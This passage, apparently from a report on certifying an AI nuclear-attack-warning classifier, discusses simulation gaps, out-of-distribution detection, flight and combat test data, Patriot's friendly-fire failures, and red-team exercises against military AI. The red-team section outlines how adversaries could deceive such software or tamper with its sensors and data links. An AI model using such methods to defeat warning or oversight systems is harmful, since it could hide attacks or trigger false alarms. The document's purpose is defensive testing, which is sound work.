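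The same thing happened with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of closely related genetic markers. The models scored about equally on British patients, but their scores varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. A model's rank on the British patients barely predicted its rank on the others (the correlation was 0.135). In another experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. The copies scored within a fraction of a point of each other on the standard test but differed more on harder images.

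For attack warning, this means two classifiers could detect the same 99% of simulated attacks for different reasons. One might rely on the number of missiles and the other on how regularly they were launched, because these features always occurred together in the simulator. The classifiers would then disagree about an attack with irregular launches. A tester can look for this problem by training the classifier several times with different random starts and comparing the copies on unusual attacks. Where the copies disagree, the training data do not determine the answer. The manual tells test planners to allow for differences between models trained on the same data. A certificate therefore covers one trained copy, even if the manufacturer can produce another from the same code and data.

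A US Air Force experiment tested a target-recognition program on data unlike its training data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One. The program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The test data came from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time. The 90% in the title was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a score from an earlier test.

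This is one general's account of an experimental program, and he didn't say how many trials were run. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change hurt performance. Still, an attack-warning classifier could face the same combination if it were trained on single launches recorded by old satellites and then had to classify a salvo recorded by new ones. It is just as worrying that the Air Force software's confidence score stayed high, because an officer using software with such scores, like the Defense Innovation Unit's planned tool, might reasonably expect a low score when the output is unreliable.

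### Tests on measured data since 2025

The experiment and the 2020 work are old by the standards of machine learning. In several newer studies, classifiers trained on simulated data and tested on measurements still show the gap, although its size varies greatly.

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained models to recognise ten vehicles in radar images. A model trained only on simulated images identified the vehicle correctly in 43% of measured images. Adding just 250 measured images to its training data doubled that to 86%. The researchers also averaged the outputs of 25 models. This raised accuracy to 92% when the training data included measured images, but lowered it to 35% when all the images were simulated. Averaging cancels only errors that differ from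 model to model, so it cannot remove an error that all the models learned from the same simulator.

In France, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, did far better without any measured training images. They used ordinary 3D vehicle models from the internet and reached 87% on measured data. During training, their method randomly varies the noise, image sharpness, background and vehicle position, and slightly alters each image to make it as hard as possible for the model. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from this method, because the data sets differ and Flynn and colleagues also trained their models to reject unfamiliar vehicles.

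The French team's experiments also tested the effect of simulating the way radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Accuracy on measured images was 78% when the simulator left these bounces out, 79% when it included them with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with various kinds of rough ground. A team with no measured images might never have learned that simulating flat ground instead of rough ground lowered accuracy by several points.

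Simulated tests overstated the classifiers' accuracy. The final models averaged almost 94% on new simulated images, which the team had deliberately distorted to imitate the gap with reality, but 87% on measured images. The error rate in the simulated test was therefore only about half the rate on measured images. Using more images also made little difference. When the team increased the number from 21,600 to 648,000 by adding different ground surfaces, the best accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

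Testers should report results for each scenario family, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. In the 2025 study with two simulators, classifiers trained on the combined data scored 88% overall but only 76% on the T-72 tank, which they often mistook for the similar T-62. An attack-warning classifier might likewise do well on average but badly on the type of attack that most resembles a test launch.

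The infrared results from Liiv and colleagues are closer to satellite warning, though their sensors pointed up at drones rather than down at missiles. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they found and outlined drones in real thermal images. Their best type of detector scored 0.46 after training on 20,000 artificial images, 0.70 after training on 100 real ones, and 0.71 after training on both. They did not repeat their training runs, so the difference of 0.01 could be chance. For other detectors, training on artificial images and then real ones gave a bigger improvement over real images alone. The artificial images came from an image generator and 3D drawing software, not a physical model of heat, so a physical simulation of missile plumes might do better.

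All these studies needed measured data to discover the gap. A developer of software that recognises a nuclear attack has no equivalent of Flynn's 250 images, or of the measured pictures from which the French team learned that its simulated ground was too smooth.

Testers cannot rely on matching a simulator closely to known targets. Camus and colleagues describe an earlier result of almost 95% on a data set whose makers had carefully matched the simulated vehicles to the real ones. In a slightly harder setting, the result fell to 66%. Such matching also requires details that an adversary is unlikely to supply.

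### Whether software can recognise the unfamiliar

If a simulator cannot cover every attack, the classifier could instead flag data unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The officer could then receive one of three messages: "attack", "no attack" or "unfamiliar".

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, examines mathematically when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. If the two kinds of data overlap, so that the same reading could come from either, no program can succeed in general. Success is not guaranteed even when they do not overlap. The task becomes learnable under extra conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single method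 should be expected to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They prove that a program can learn the task if a gap of known minimum size separates unfamiliar data from familiar data, though there is no limit on how many examples it may need. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. Without a gap, the task can be impossible, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar. Both papers concern guarantees that must hold in every permitted case. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that existing methods work reasonably well in practice, perhaps because real data are easier than the worst case.

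In attack warning, the size of the gap depends partly on the enemy. A massed launch of an unknown missile type would probably stand out from everything in the archive. But in its first minute, a missile on a test flight could produce the same readings as the same missile fired at a city, and training on launch data cannot remove that overlap. An attacker seeking surprise would try to create it.

Testers can at least measure how well the classifier flags the unfamiliar events they can think of. Flynn and colleagues kept some vehicles out of training and checked whether the model gave them weaker scores than the vehicles it was trained on. When the model was trained only on simulated images, it scored a random unknown vehicle below a random known one about 82% of the time. With 250 measured images and 25 models averaged together, this rose to 95%. A tester could similarly remove one missile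 type or a whole scenario family from the classifier's training data, then check whether the classifier gives an "unfamiliar" message when that type or family appears.

Such a message would have been appropriate for the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because the crew would have learned from it that the software's usual judgement might not apply, though not whether the rocket was an attack.

### What physics can settle

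Simulation is easiest to justify where physics limits what an enemy can do. To reach another continent, a ballistic missile has to accelerate to roughly seven kilometres a second. Even ignoring air resistance and gravity, a single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.7 kilometres a second needs a launch mass about 13 times its final mass, so more than 90% of its launch mass is propellant. Burning that much propellant in a few minutes releases a great deal of heat, regardless of who built the missile or what it is for.

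*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates how well a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up could detect a missile plume, assuming the plume emits ten million watts per unit of solid angle. The light that arrives is about 780,000 times the sensor's noise level, so detection is practically certain. The same calculation gives a 99.9% chance of detecting an SR-71 spy plane, which the paper assumes is 100,000 times dimmer. A missile's designers could therefore dim its plume a great deal without hiding it from such a sensor.

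The calculation assumes no clouds, absorption by the air or bright backgrounds. It also allows one false detection per million looks, or about one per image for a sensor with a million pixels, so later software would still have to sort them out. The margin applies to large rockets, and the calculation gives an ordinary jet engine almost no chance of detection from that height. A claim based on rocket plumes should therefore not extend to cruise missiles, many of which use small jet engines.

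Physics also constrains a missile's path, because gravity determines most of a ballistic flight once the engines stop. A simulator given the missile's position and speed at that point can predict the rest well. Varying the simulation can cover much of the remaining uncertainty about details. When Camus and colleagues trained models on nine kinds of rough ground at once, the models did as well on measured images as those trained on the single best kind, without anyone having to know in advance which kind was best. Engineers could vary plume brightness, burn time, cloud and sensor noise in the same way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends automatic variation of this kind, although it does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as this classifier.

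Simulation best supports the first two of the five parts of the detection claim, that the system sees a launch and that it tracks the missile correctly, at least for ballistic missiles. Engineers can check both kinds of simulation against real flights. Counting the missiles is harder because plumes overlap in a large salvo and software may lose tracks, but engineers can model those effects and compare their results for smaller salvos with data from regional wars. They can calculate the launch point and the target of a ballistic warhead in much the same way, but not the target of a warhead that manoeuvres after its engines stop.

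Simulation helps much less with the last part, judging that the launches are an attack, because no law of physics determines what an enemy intends or how many missiles it fires first. Simulation can still test whether the classifier follows a stated rule, such as reporting any 20 tracked missiles that are heading for the country. It is also good at finding faults, since a single miss in a plausible simulated attack gives engineers something to investigate even if the simulator is imperfect. Another success in a family of attacks they have already tested adds very little. A certifier could therefore accept simulated runs as evidence that the classifier reports 200 correctly tracked missiles, but still have no detection rate for a strike that begins with three.

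## Using flight tests, live fire and combat launches

Simulators reproduce only the effects their builders thought to include, so testers also need real launches. Raymond O'Toole, then acting head of the Pentagon's central test office (DOT&E), wrote in its *Director's Introduction* that realistic trials routinely reveal new ways for equipment to fail, and that simulations need to be checked against live data.

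### Two meanings of "live fire"

In American law, a live-fire test is a test of survivability or lethality, not just any trial with real missiles. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) contains the procedures, which also apply to missile defence.

A warning radar has no weapon, so these tests concern how well it would survive an attack. Testers examine how easily an enemy could attack the radar, how much an attack would disrupt its work, and how well the crew could recover. The attack might involve explosives, hacking, jamming, lasers or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, for example, Space Force testers checked whether the warning radar at Fylingdales in England could withstand hackers with inside or nearby access, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for the 2025 fiscal year. That test did not examine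 whether the radar's software can tell a warhead from a satellite.

The procedures require testers to assess whether a system's users can "detect, identify, and respond to the threat". The threat here is an attack on the system itself, such as an intruder in the radar's network, though a reader could mistake it for a missile attack. An attack-warning classifier could pass every such test and still report the rising moon as a missile attack. If a certificate mentions live-fire testing, the reader should check which kind the testers did.

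The legal kind matters to the classifier in one respect, because its sensors may have to keep working after nuclear explosions. DOT&E says the Pentagon still needs to build facilities for testing under certain conditions, including nuclear effects.

### What a real launch supplies

In June 2025 the US Missile Defense Agency used a target resembling an intercontinental missile to test a new radar in Alaska. The radar found and tracked the target and sent its data through the command network, and the homeland defence system simulated an interception. If testers had run the classifier in shadow operation during the test, it would have received data on a real missile, with the sensors' actual noise, gaps and delays. The agency also knew the target's true path, so testers could have checked the classifier's output against it.

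The same flight also tested new software for classifying objects on an older warning radar in Alaska. Collins (2026), the agency's director, told Congress that the software was "a huge success" and that the agency was arranging to install it on the other radars of that type. This test may be the closest public parallel to testing an attack-warning classifier. Collins gave no error rate, and a single flight could not have provided one. The Space Force had also tested the software in simulation that spring. DOT&E approved the plans for both tests but observed neither.

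Real launches also reveal faults in the sensors. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* describes a new destroyer whose radar tracked two medium-range targets but behaved abnormally. As a result, testers lacked some of the data they needed to validate a simulation of the ship's combat system. Sometimes the missile malfunctions, as in an American test launch in November 2023. Data from such a flight helps the classifier's developers because a simulator that assumes missiles work properly would never produce it.

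DOT&E's list of homeland defence tests for fiscal 2025 includes only three launches: the Alaska target and two routine tests of American intercontinental missiles. At three a year, these launches alone would take a century to supply 299 trials of whether the sensors track a long-range missile correctly. None would test the full detection claim stated earlier, which requires at least 20 missiles flying towards the United States.

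In planned tests, the agency also knows roughly when and where the missile will fly, and nobody on duty has reason to think that a war has begun. The missile is American, even when engineers have built it to resemble a foreign one, and Americans choose its flight plan. A test launch can therefore show how sensors and software handle a particular missile, but not how an enemy would attack.

### The record of homeland missile defence

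The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is the best public example of what flight tests can show about defence against long-range missiles. Its interceptors are kept in silos in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that separates from its rocket in space and steers into the incoming warhead.

Between 1999 and late 2018, the system succeeded in 10 of 18 interception attempts, according to the Department of Defense (2018). A later count by the Missile Defense Agency, archived in December 2021, gives 12 successes in 19 attempts. That is two more successes but only one more attempt, perhaps because a 2019 test used two interceptors. Even if all 19 tests had been alike, 12 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was at least about 42%. The system made another successful interception in December 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency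 Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly*.

Interception scores are of little use for judging warning, though. In one failed test, the cooling of the kill vehicle's infrared sensor malfunctioned, and in another the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. The warning sensors could have worked perfectly both times. A successful interception doesn't necessarily show that the system's sensors work, either. In the first success, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor in place of the system's own sensors, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. To learn about warning from such tests, testers have to score each sensor's reports, their timing and the software's output separately from the interception.

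Later tests were more demanding. In 2017 the system hit an intercontinental-class target for the first time. The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The first "salvo" test followed in March 2019. The salvo was two interceptors fired at a single target, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*, so it did not test the system against several incoming missiles.

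DOT&E is more critical of the test programme as a whole. It found in both annual reports that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. Tests and simulations have included only a limited range of countermeasures, jamming and attack sizes. This is compatible with Syring's claim, because a target can closely resemble an enemy missile even when the other test conditions are unlike those of a war.

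DOT&E concluded in fiscal 2025 that the system has demonstrated it can defend the country against a "small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all the supporting sensors are available. The office also said nobody could fully assess the effectiveness of the wider missile defence system without a detailed simulation of all of it. The agency had been developing one, but withdrew its funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the next year.

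The agency cannot fly enough targets to represent a large attack, so it has to simulate one, but it needs realistic flights to validate the simulation. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E judged the existing simulations inadequate for operational assessments, although testers had accredited more than 90% of the models of sensors and weapons for use in ground tests. The gaps included newer enemy missiles and the debris from interceptions. Debris could also matter to a warning classifier, which might count the fragments as more missiles.

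In November 2023, the Army assessed a new radar in a three-day simulated air battle, using unaccredited models. DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate because it was uncertain whether the results represented reality. A certifier could cite that ruling when a manufacturer offers thousands of simulated nuclear attacks as an operational test.

Limited resources also restrict what flight tests can establish. DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it provided too few resources for future flight tests. Two ageing ships that collect data at sea were a major part of the problem. The agency has since secured the funding to replace one ship and part of the funding to replace the other, but does not expect the new ships to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

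### Testing Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, announced in August 2026 that the programme had held two tests, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He told reporters that both had shown the system would be effective against current threats, but he did not identify the equipment, according to Aerospace America (2026). He called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the programme must do to deliver in 2028.

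The two tests concentrated on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said the aim was to "learn where failure is". That is a sensible aim for early tests, and people testing a classifier should share it. But trials chosen to push a system to its limits are not a random sample of attacks, so their success rate does not estimate the probability of detecting an attack.

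The programme plans bigger tests over the next year. Collins told Congress that the Missile Defense Agency, which leads the testing, wants to combine flight, ground and cyber tests and hold them at least once a quarter. This would give engineers frequent chances to find faults, though each software change would restart the count of trials. In August, DefenseScoop reported that further tests depended on funding for fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that by November the programme was continuing on money already committed from fiscal 2026.

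The schedule leaves little time to act on the test results. NDTV's *Trump Plans To Test 'Golden Dome' Missile System In 2028* described plans for a first major integrated test in 2028, the year Guetlein expects the shield to be operational. A source told CNN that this test might be only the first phase. The new homeland interceptor will not make its first two complete test flights until 2029.

Guetlein's Golden Dome office has a system called ApexR that will combine sensor data and use AI to interpret them during operations. A certifier would want to know whether ApexR only arranges data for people to judge or also decides what counts as an attack. Guetlein did not say how his office is testing it. DOT&E has to review the agency's test plans, but Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E shortly after it disclosed that it would have a role in Golden Dome, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster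 KRDO. The timing doesn't prove that the disclosure caused the cuts.

### What Patriot's trials found and missed

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its history shows how faults can survive years of testing and then cause deaths in combat.

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the government audit that traced the failure to software in the battery's control computer. The error in its tracking calculation grew the longer the computer ran, so a short trial with a freshly started computer could easily have missed it.

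Patriot's overall performance in that war was also hard to measure. The Pentagon's early reports were glowing, but a later government study found that only 9% of interception attempts were reliably successful, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) argues that Patriot's apparent success encouraged a culture in which crews reacted quickly and trusted the system without question.

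During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the 30 days of the war. Patriot therefore made about one fatal mistake per 20,500 friendly flights. If each flight had carried that risk, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of showing no mistakes. Patriot also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Yet 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.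 The ratio of harmless events to attacks would be far higher for an attack-warning classifier.

Trials had already revealed part of the problem. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and the crews' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it.

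The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), describes a combination of circumstances that a trial could easily omit. It reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria for an anti-radar missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

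The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules, but their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that, according to an Army briefing, twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

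The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Testers of a warning classifier should therefore record how long each false alarm lasts as well as how many there are. Crews need different instructions if false alarms usually clear within a minute than if they persist.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. DOT&E later said that testing the system properly required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Testing the classifier properly likewise means mixing simulated attacks into a normal flow of harmless launches, sensor faults and late messages. The people who will use the software also need to know what weaknesses testers find.

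### Missile salvos from 2024 to 2026

American sensors have collected far more data on large salvos during Iran's recent attacks than they could in any test programme. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles at Israel. That October it fired more than 200 ballistic missiles. More attacks followed during the 12-day war of June 2025 and the American operation of March 2026. Collins called the ballistic missile attacks the largest the world has experienced.

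There is much less public evidence on how well the warning systems worked. Satellites helped warn American and Israeli forces of the 2024 attacks. DOT&E reports that American radars tracked Iranian missiles during raids, that infrared satellites "contributed to situational awareness", and that the command network passed on threat data under stress. Neither DOT&E nor Collins has publicly said how many launches the sensors missed, how many false tracks they reported or how late the warnings were.

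Their judgements of the defences also differ in tone. Collins told Congress in April 2026 that the network was performing "exactly as intended". DOT&E was more reserved, saying that Patriot showed "some capability" against a raid when Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they cover different events. DOT&E also disclosed that it had no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance, and without such data an independent tester can add little to the operators' own account.

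Combat can also disrupt planned testing. The Missile Defense Agency cancelled a flight test of THAAD, another American missile defence system, because real-world events made equipment and a unit unavailable. As of the fiscal 2024 report, THAAD had not fired an interceptor in a flight test since fiscal 2019 and would not do so again until fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, American forces have fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors in defence of Israel.

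The agency has used the combat data to improve its software. In the year before April 2026, it sent ships 15 rapid software updates incorporating lessons from the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. DOT&E values the analysis of combat data and says it has identified features the agency should add to its tests, but recommends that THAAD's updates also go through operational testing.

### Whether a conventional salvo counts as a trial

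The main argument for counting conventional salvos as tests is that infrared satellites and radars cannot detect what is inside a warhead. A missile's plume and path would look much the same if it carried a nuclear warhead of similar weight and shape. A salvo of 100 conventional missiles therefore tests whether the system can detect, track and count 100 missiles of that type.

Salvos also have many features that planned tests lack. A real enemy chooses the timing, targets and mix of weapons, crews work under strain, and the network must carry large amounts of data. If the classifier failed during such an attack, the result would be hard to dismiss as irrelevant to nuclear warning.

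One argument against using combat launches as tests is that missiles fired from Iran at Israel fly for a much shorter time than intercontinental missiles. They do not test how warning radars in Alaska or Greenland would handle a large attack on the United States. None of these salvos has included a nuclear explosion, which might blind some sensors partway through the attack.

The number of independent trials is also smaller than the number of salvos. Salvos from one country share missile types, commanders and habits, much as simulated attacks from one scenario family share assumptions. If a war produced 40 salvos and the correlation between the classifier's results were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent trials under the earlier formula. A different attacker could still do something the classifier had never encountered.

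How testers should label a missile salvo against Israel depends on what the classifier is certified to recognise. If it is certified to recognise a missile attack on any defended area, the salvo is a positive example and the right answer is "attack". If it is certified to recognise a nuclear attack on the United States, the right answer is "no attack", and the salvo counts as a harmless event in the false-alarm record. That makes it valuable, because testers have few opportunities to measure false alarms in wartime.

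Engineers could try to use the recordings for both purposes. They could change the defended area in a copy of the software from the United States to Israel, replay the data and see whether the classifier raised an alarm. This would test how the classifier handles a real attack, which no planned launch can do. But the flights would be shorter than in an attack on the United States and the sensors would be different, so success would be only weak evidence that the classifier would identify such an attack.

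A small nuclear strike by a regional power might look almost exactly like a conventional salvo. Recorded salvos would then be excellent tests of whether the classifier detects the missiles, but not of whether it identifies the attack as nuclear, because the sensor data might contain nothing that distinguishes a nuclear strike from a conventional one before the first explosion. A certifier should therefore use conventional salvos to test detection, tracking and counting of similar missiles, and to test for false alarms in wartime, but should not count them as successful detections of a nuclear attack.

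| Kind of launch | What it can stand in for | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Space launch | A large rocket plume seen through real weather, and the handling of launch notices | A warhead's path to a target |
| Test of an American intercontinental missile | One long-range flight with a known true path | Foreign missiles, several missiles at once |
| Target missile in an interception test | One imitation of an enemy missile, sometimes with decoys or debris | Surprise, a large attack, an enemy's own tactics |
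| Foreign missile test | The plume and flight of an adversary's real missile | The same missile fired in a mass attack |
| Large integrated test, as planned for Golden Dome | Sensors, software and command links working together under load | An enemy's choices, later versions of the software |
| Conventional salvo in war | Many hostile missiles at once, crews under strain, false alarms in wartime | Intercontinental attack, nuclear effects on sensors, recognition of an attack as nuclear |

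## Using red teams and exercises

Testers can use launches from test ranges and wars to see how an attack-warning classifier handles missiles, but few of those launches were meant to fool American warning software, as a nuclear attacker might well try to do. A red team plays that attacker and tries to make the system fail, by hiding an attack or provoking a false alarm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain in a study of Air Force AI that red teams are needed because an adversary can mislead the software through camouflage, concealment or deception even when cyber defences are strong. In a full exercise, a crew also takes part, so testers can see how people and software perform together.

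### Planning the exercise

The planners first decide how much the red team may know. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists four levels of access for a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency is building a red team for military AI. The levels have roughly these meanings:

| Access | What the team typically has | If the team succeeds | If the team fails |
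|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its parameters and its training data | An enemy might need a spy to find the same weakness | Fairly reassuring |
| Gray-box | Some of these, such as design documents | An enemy with some inside knowledge could find it | Somewhat reassuring |
| Black-box | The ability to enter data and see the output | An enemy with a copy could find it | Less reassuring |
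| Hidden-box | Only general knowledge | An outsider could find it | Hardly reassuring |

The planners also decide what the red team may interfere with. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. A red team confined to the model would not have examined the message-relaying device where the false alarm of June 1980 began.

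SABER allows no back-and-forth between its red team and the "blue team" that runs the system during the exercise. A classifier's developers should likewise not learn the red team's plan in advance, because they could prepare the software for that plan alone.

Crews behave most naturally when they aren't warned of an exercise, but they may also take real action in response to it. A compromise is to put a spare crew at separate consoles and tell them that some of the shift's events will be artificial, without saying which ones or whether they include an attack.

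Artificial data should go into a copy of the warning system that has no outgoing connection to real command posts. Each artificial record should carry an exercise mark, and the software should block any marked message from leaving the copy. Another crew should keep the real watch throughout. One person with no other job should be able to stop the exercise at any moment, and engineers should check afterwards that no artificial data remain.

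Before the exercise, testers write down what counts as success for the red team. Success might mean that the classifier stays below its threshold for three minutes of a simulated attack, or that the crew reports an attack when there is none. Testers score the software and the crew both separately and together. They also log the red team's failed attempts, which they need to calculate its success rate.

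### What a success or a failure proves

If the red team makes the classifier miss a simulated attack, the classifier has a weakness, no matter how many attacks it detected before. Testers need to check only that real sensors could have produced the data the team used, because otherwise the weakness may exist only in the simulation.

A failure proves much less. It shows that this team, with its skills, time and access, did not find a weakness. Let v be the probability, before the exercise, that the classifier has a serious weakness, and s the chance that the team would find it if it exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that a weakness exists is

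v(1 − s) ÷ [v(1 − s) + (1 − v)]

Suppose v is 50%. If the team would find nine weaknesses out of ten, then finding none lowers the probability that one exists to 9%. If it would find half of them, the probability falls to 33%, and if it would find only one in ten, to 47%.

Engineers can estimate s by planting faults in a copy of the software and counting how many the team finds. A team that finds six out of ten has an s of about 60% for faults of that kind, but the exercise doesn't measure how well the team finds kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The estimate also goes out of date. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that security tests have to keep changing because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks.

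### Covert tests at American airports

In one of the best-known red-team tests, undercover agents tried to carry fake weapons through checkpoints at major American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed to stop them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report cited in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* (Inserra, 2015). Seventy is a small sample, but if the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that screeners would stop no more than about 11% of attempts like these.

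John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, completed a report on covert tests that September. Its figures are classified, and it is unclear whether the 67 failures came from the same tests. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a lawmaker quoted Roth as describing failures in technology, procedures and human judgement, with "layers of security simply missing". In *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, Roth (2016) said the tests covered both the screeners and the software that picks out suspicious objects for them.

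Roth also said that the testers had no special knowledge or training and that the results were consistent at every airport, according to Techdirt's *TSA*. The testers' lack of training makes the result worse for the TSA, because experts could almost certainly get through where amateurs did. If the amateurs had failed, that would not have shown that experts would fail too.

The results did not surprise the TSA. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that the agency's own covert tests had found similar failures. Red teams depend on others to fix the faults they find. The Army likewise knew from trials that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft before the system shot down two friendly planes in 2003.

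Airport security is much easier to test realistically than attack warning. A good fake gun looks much like a real one on a scanner, and a tester can carry it through a working checkpoint. Testers of attack warning can't send 20 harmless long-range missiles towards the United States to check whether the officers on duty notice them.

### How often people miss rare things

Screeners have a difficult job partly because they rarely see a weapon. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

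Rarer targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some misses in the laboratory happen because people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. They catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. A warning console should therefore make it easy for an officer to reopen an event after dismissing it.

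A warning officer watches a changing display rather than sorting through separate pictures, but rarity affects detection there too. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people who watched for two features missed the rarer one more often and responded more slowly when they did see it. People giving up too soon cannot easily explain this, because a continuous watch has no natural end. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* suggests instead that a rare target has to stand out more before people respond to it.

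These results apply only partly to attack warning. A nuclear attack is far rarer than anything in the experiments, so nobody can estimate an officer's miss rate from them. A large attack would fill the screen and set off an alarm, so an officer would be very unlikely to overlook it. Rarity is more likely to matter when the attack is small, when the data are poor, or when the officer sees the alarm but can't believe it.

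### Hidden tests and expected drills

Many airport X-ray machines have software that tests screeners during ordinary work. It adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and soon afterwards shows the screener that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. This practice, called threat image projection, exposes screeners to threats more often and gives managers a detection rate for each screener. The rate applies only to the pictures in the software's library, which experienced screeners may come to recognise.

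Some evidence suggests that frequent practice targets help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, such as having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was including bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether their answers were right. It also made them raise more false alarms.

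A false alarm in attack warning can put bombers on alert, whereas one at an airport leads only to a bag search. Frequent artificial attacks would also give crews good reason to assume that any given attack was a test. If a crew saw one a month and a real attack came once in 1,000 years, there would be 12,000 artificial attacks for every real one. Artificial single launches would do less harm because crews already handle real ones every day, but artificial attacks belong on separate training consoles.

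But people who know they are being tested don't behave as they do at work. In one of Wolfe's studies, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had slipped into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% in a test session where half the cases had cancer. Wolfe suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. He also suggests that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect, so telling officers that their job is important will not remove it. A crew that expects a simulated attack during its shift will probably do better than it would on an ordinary night, so its score is best treated as an upper limit.

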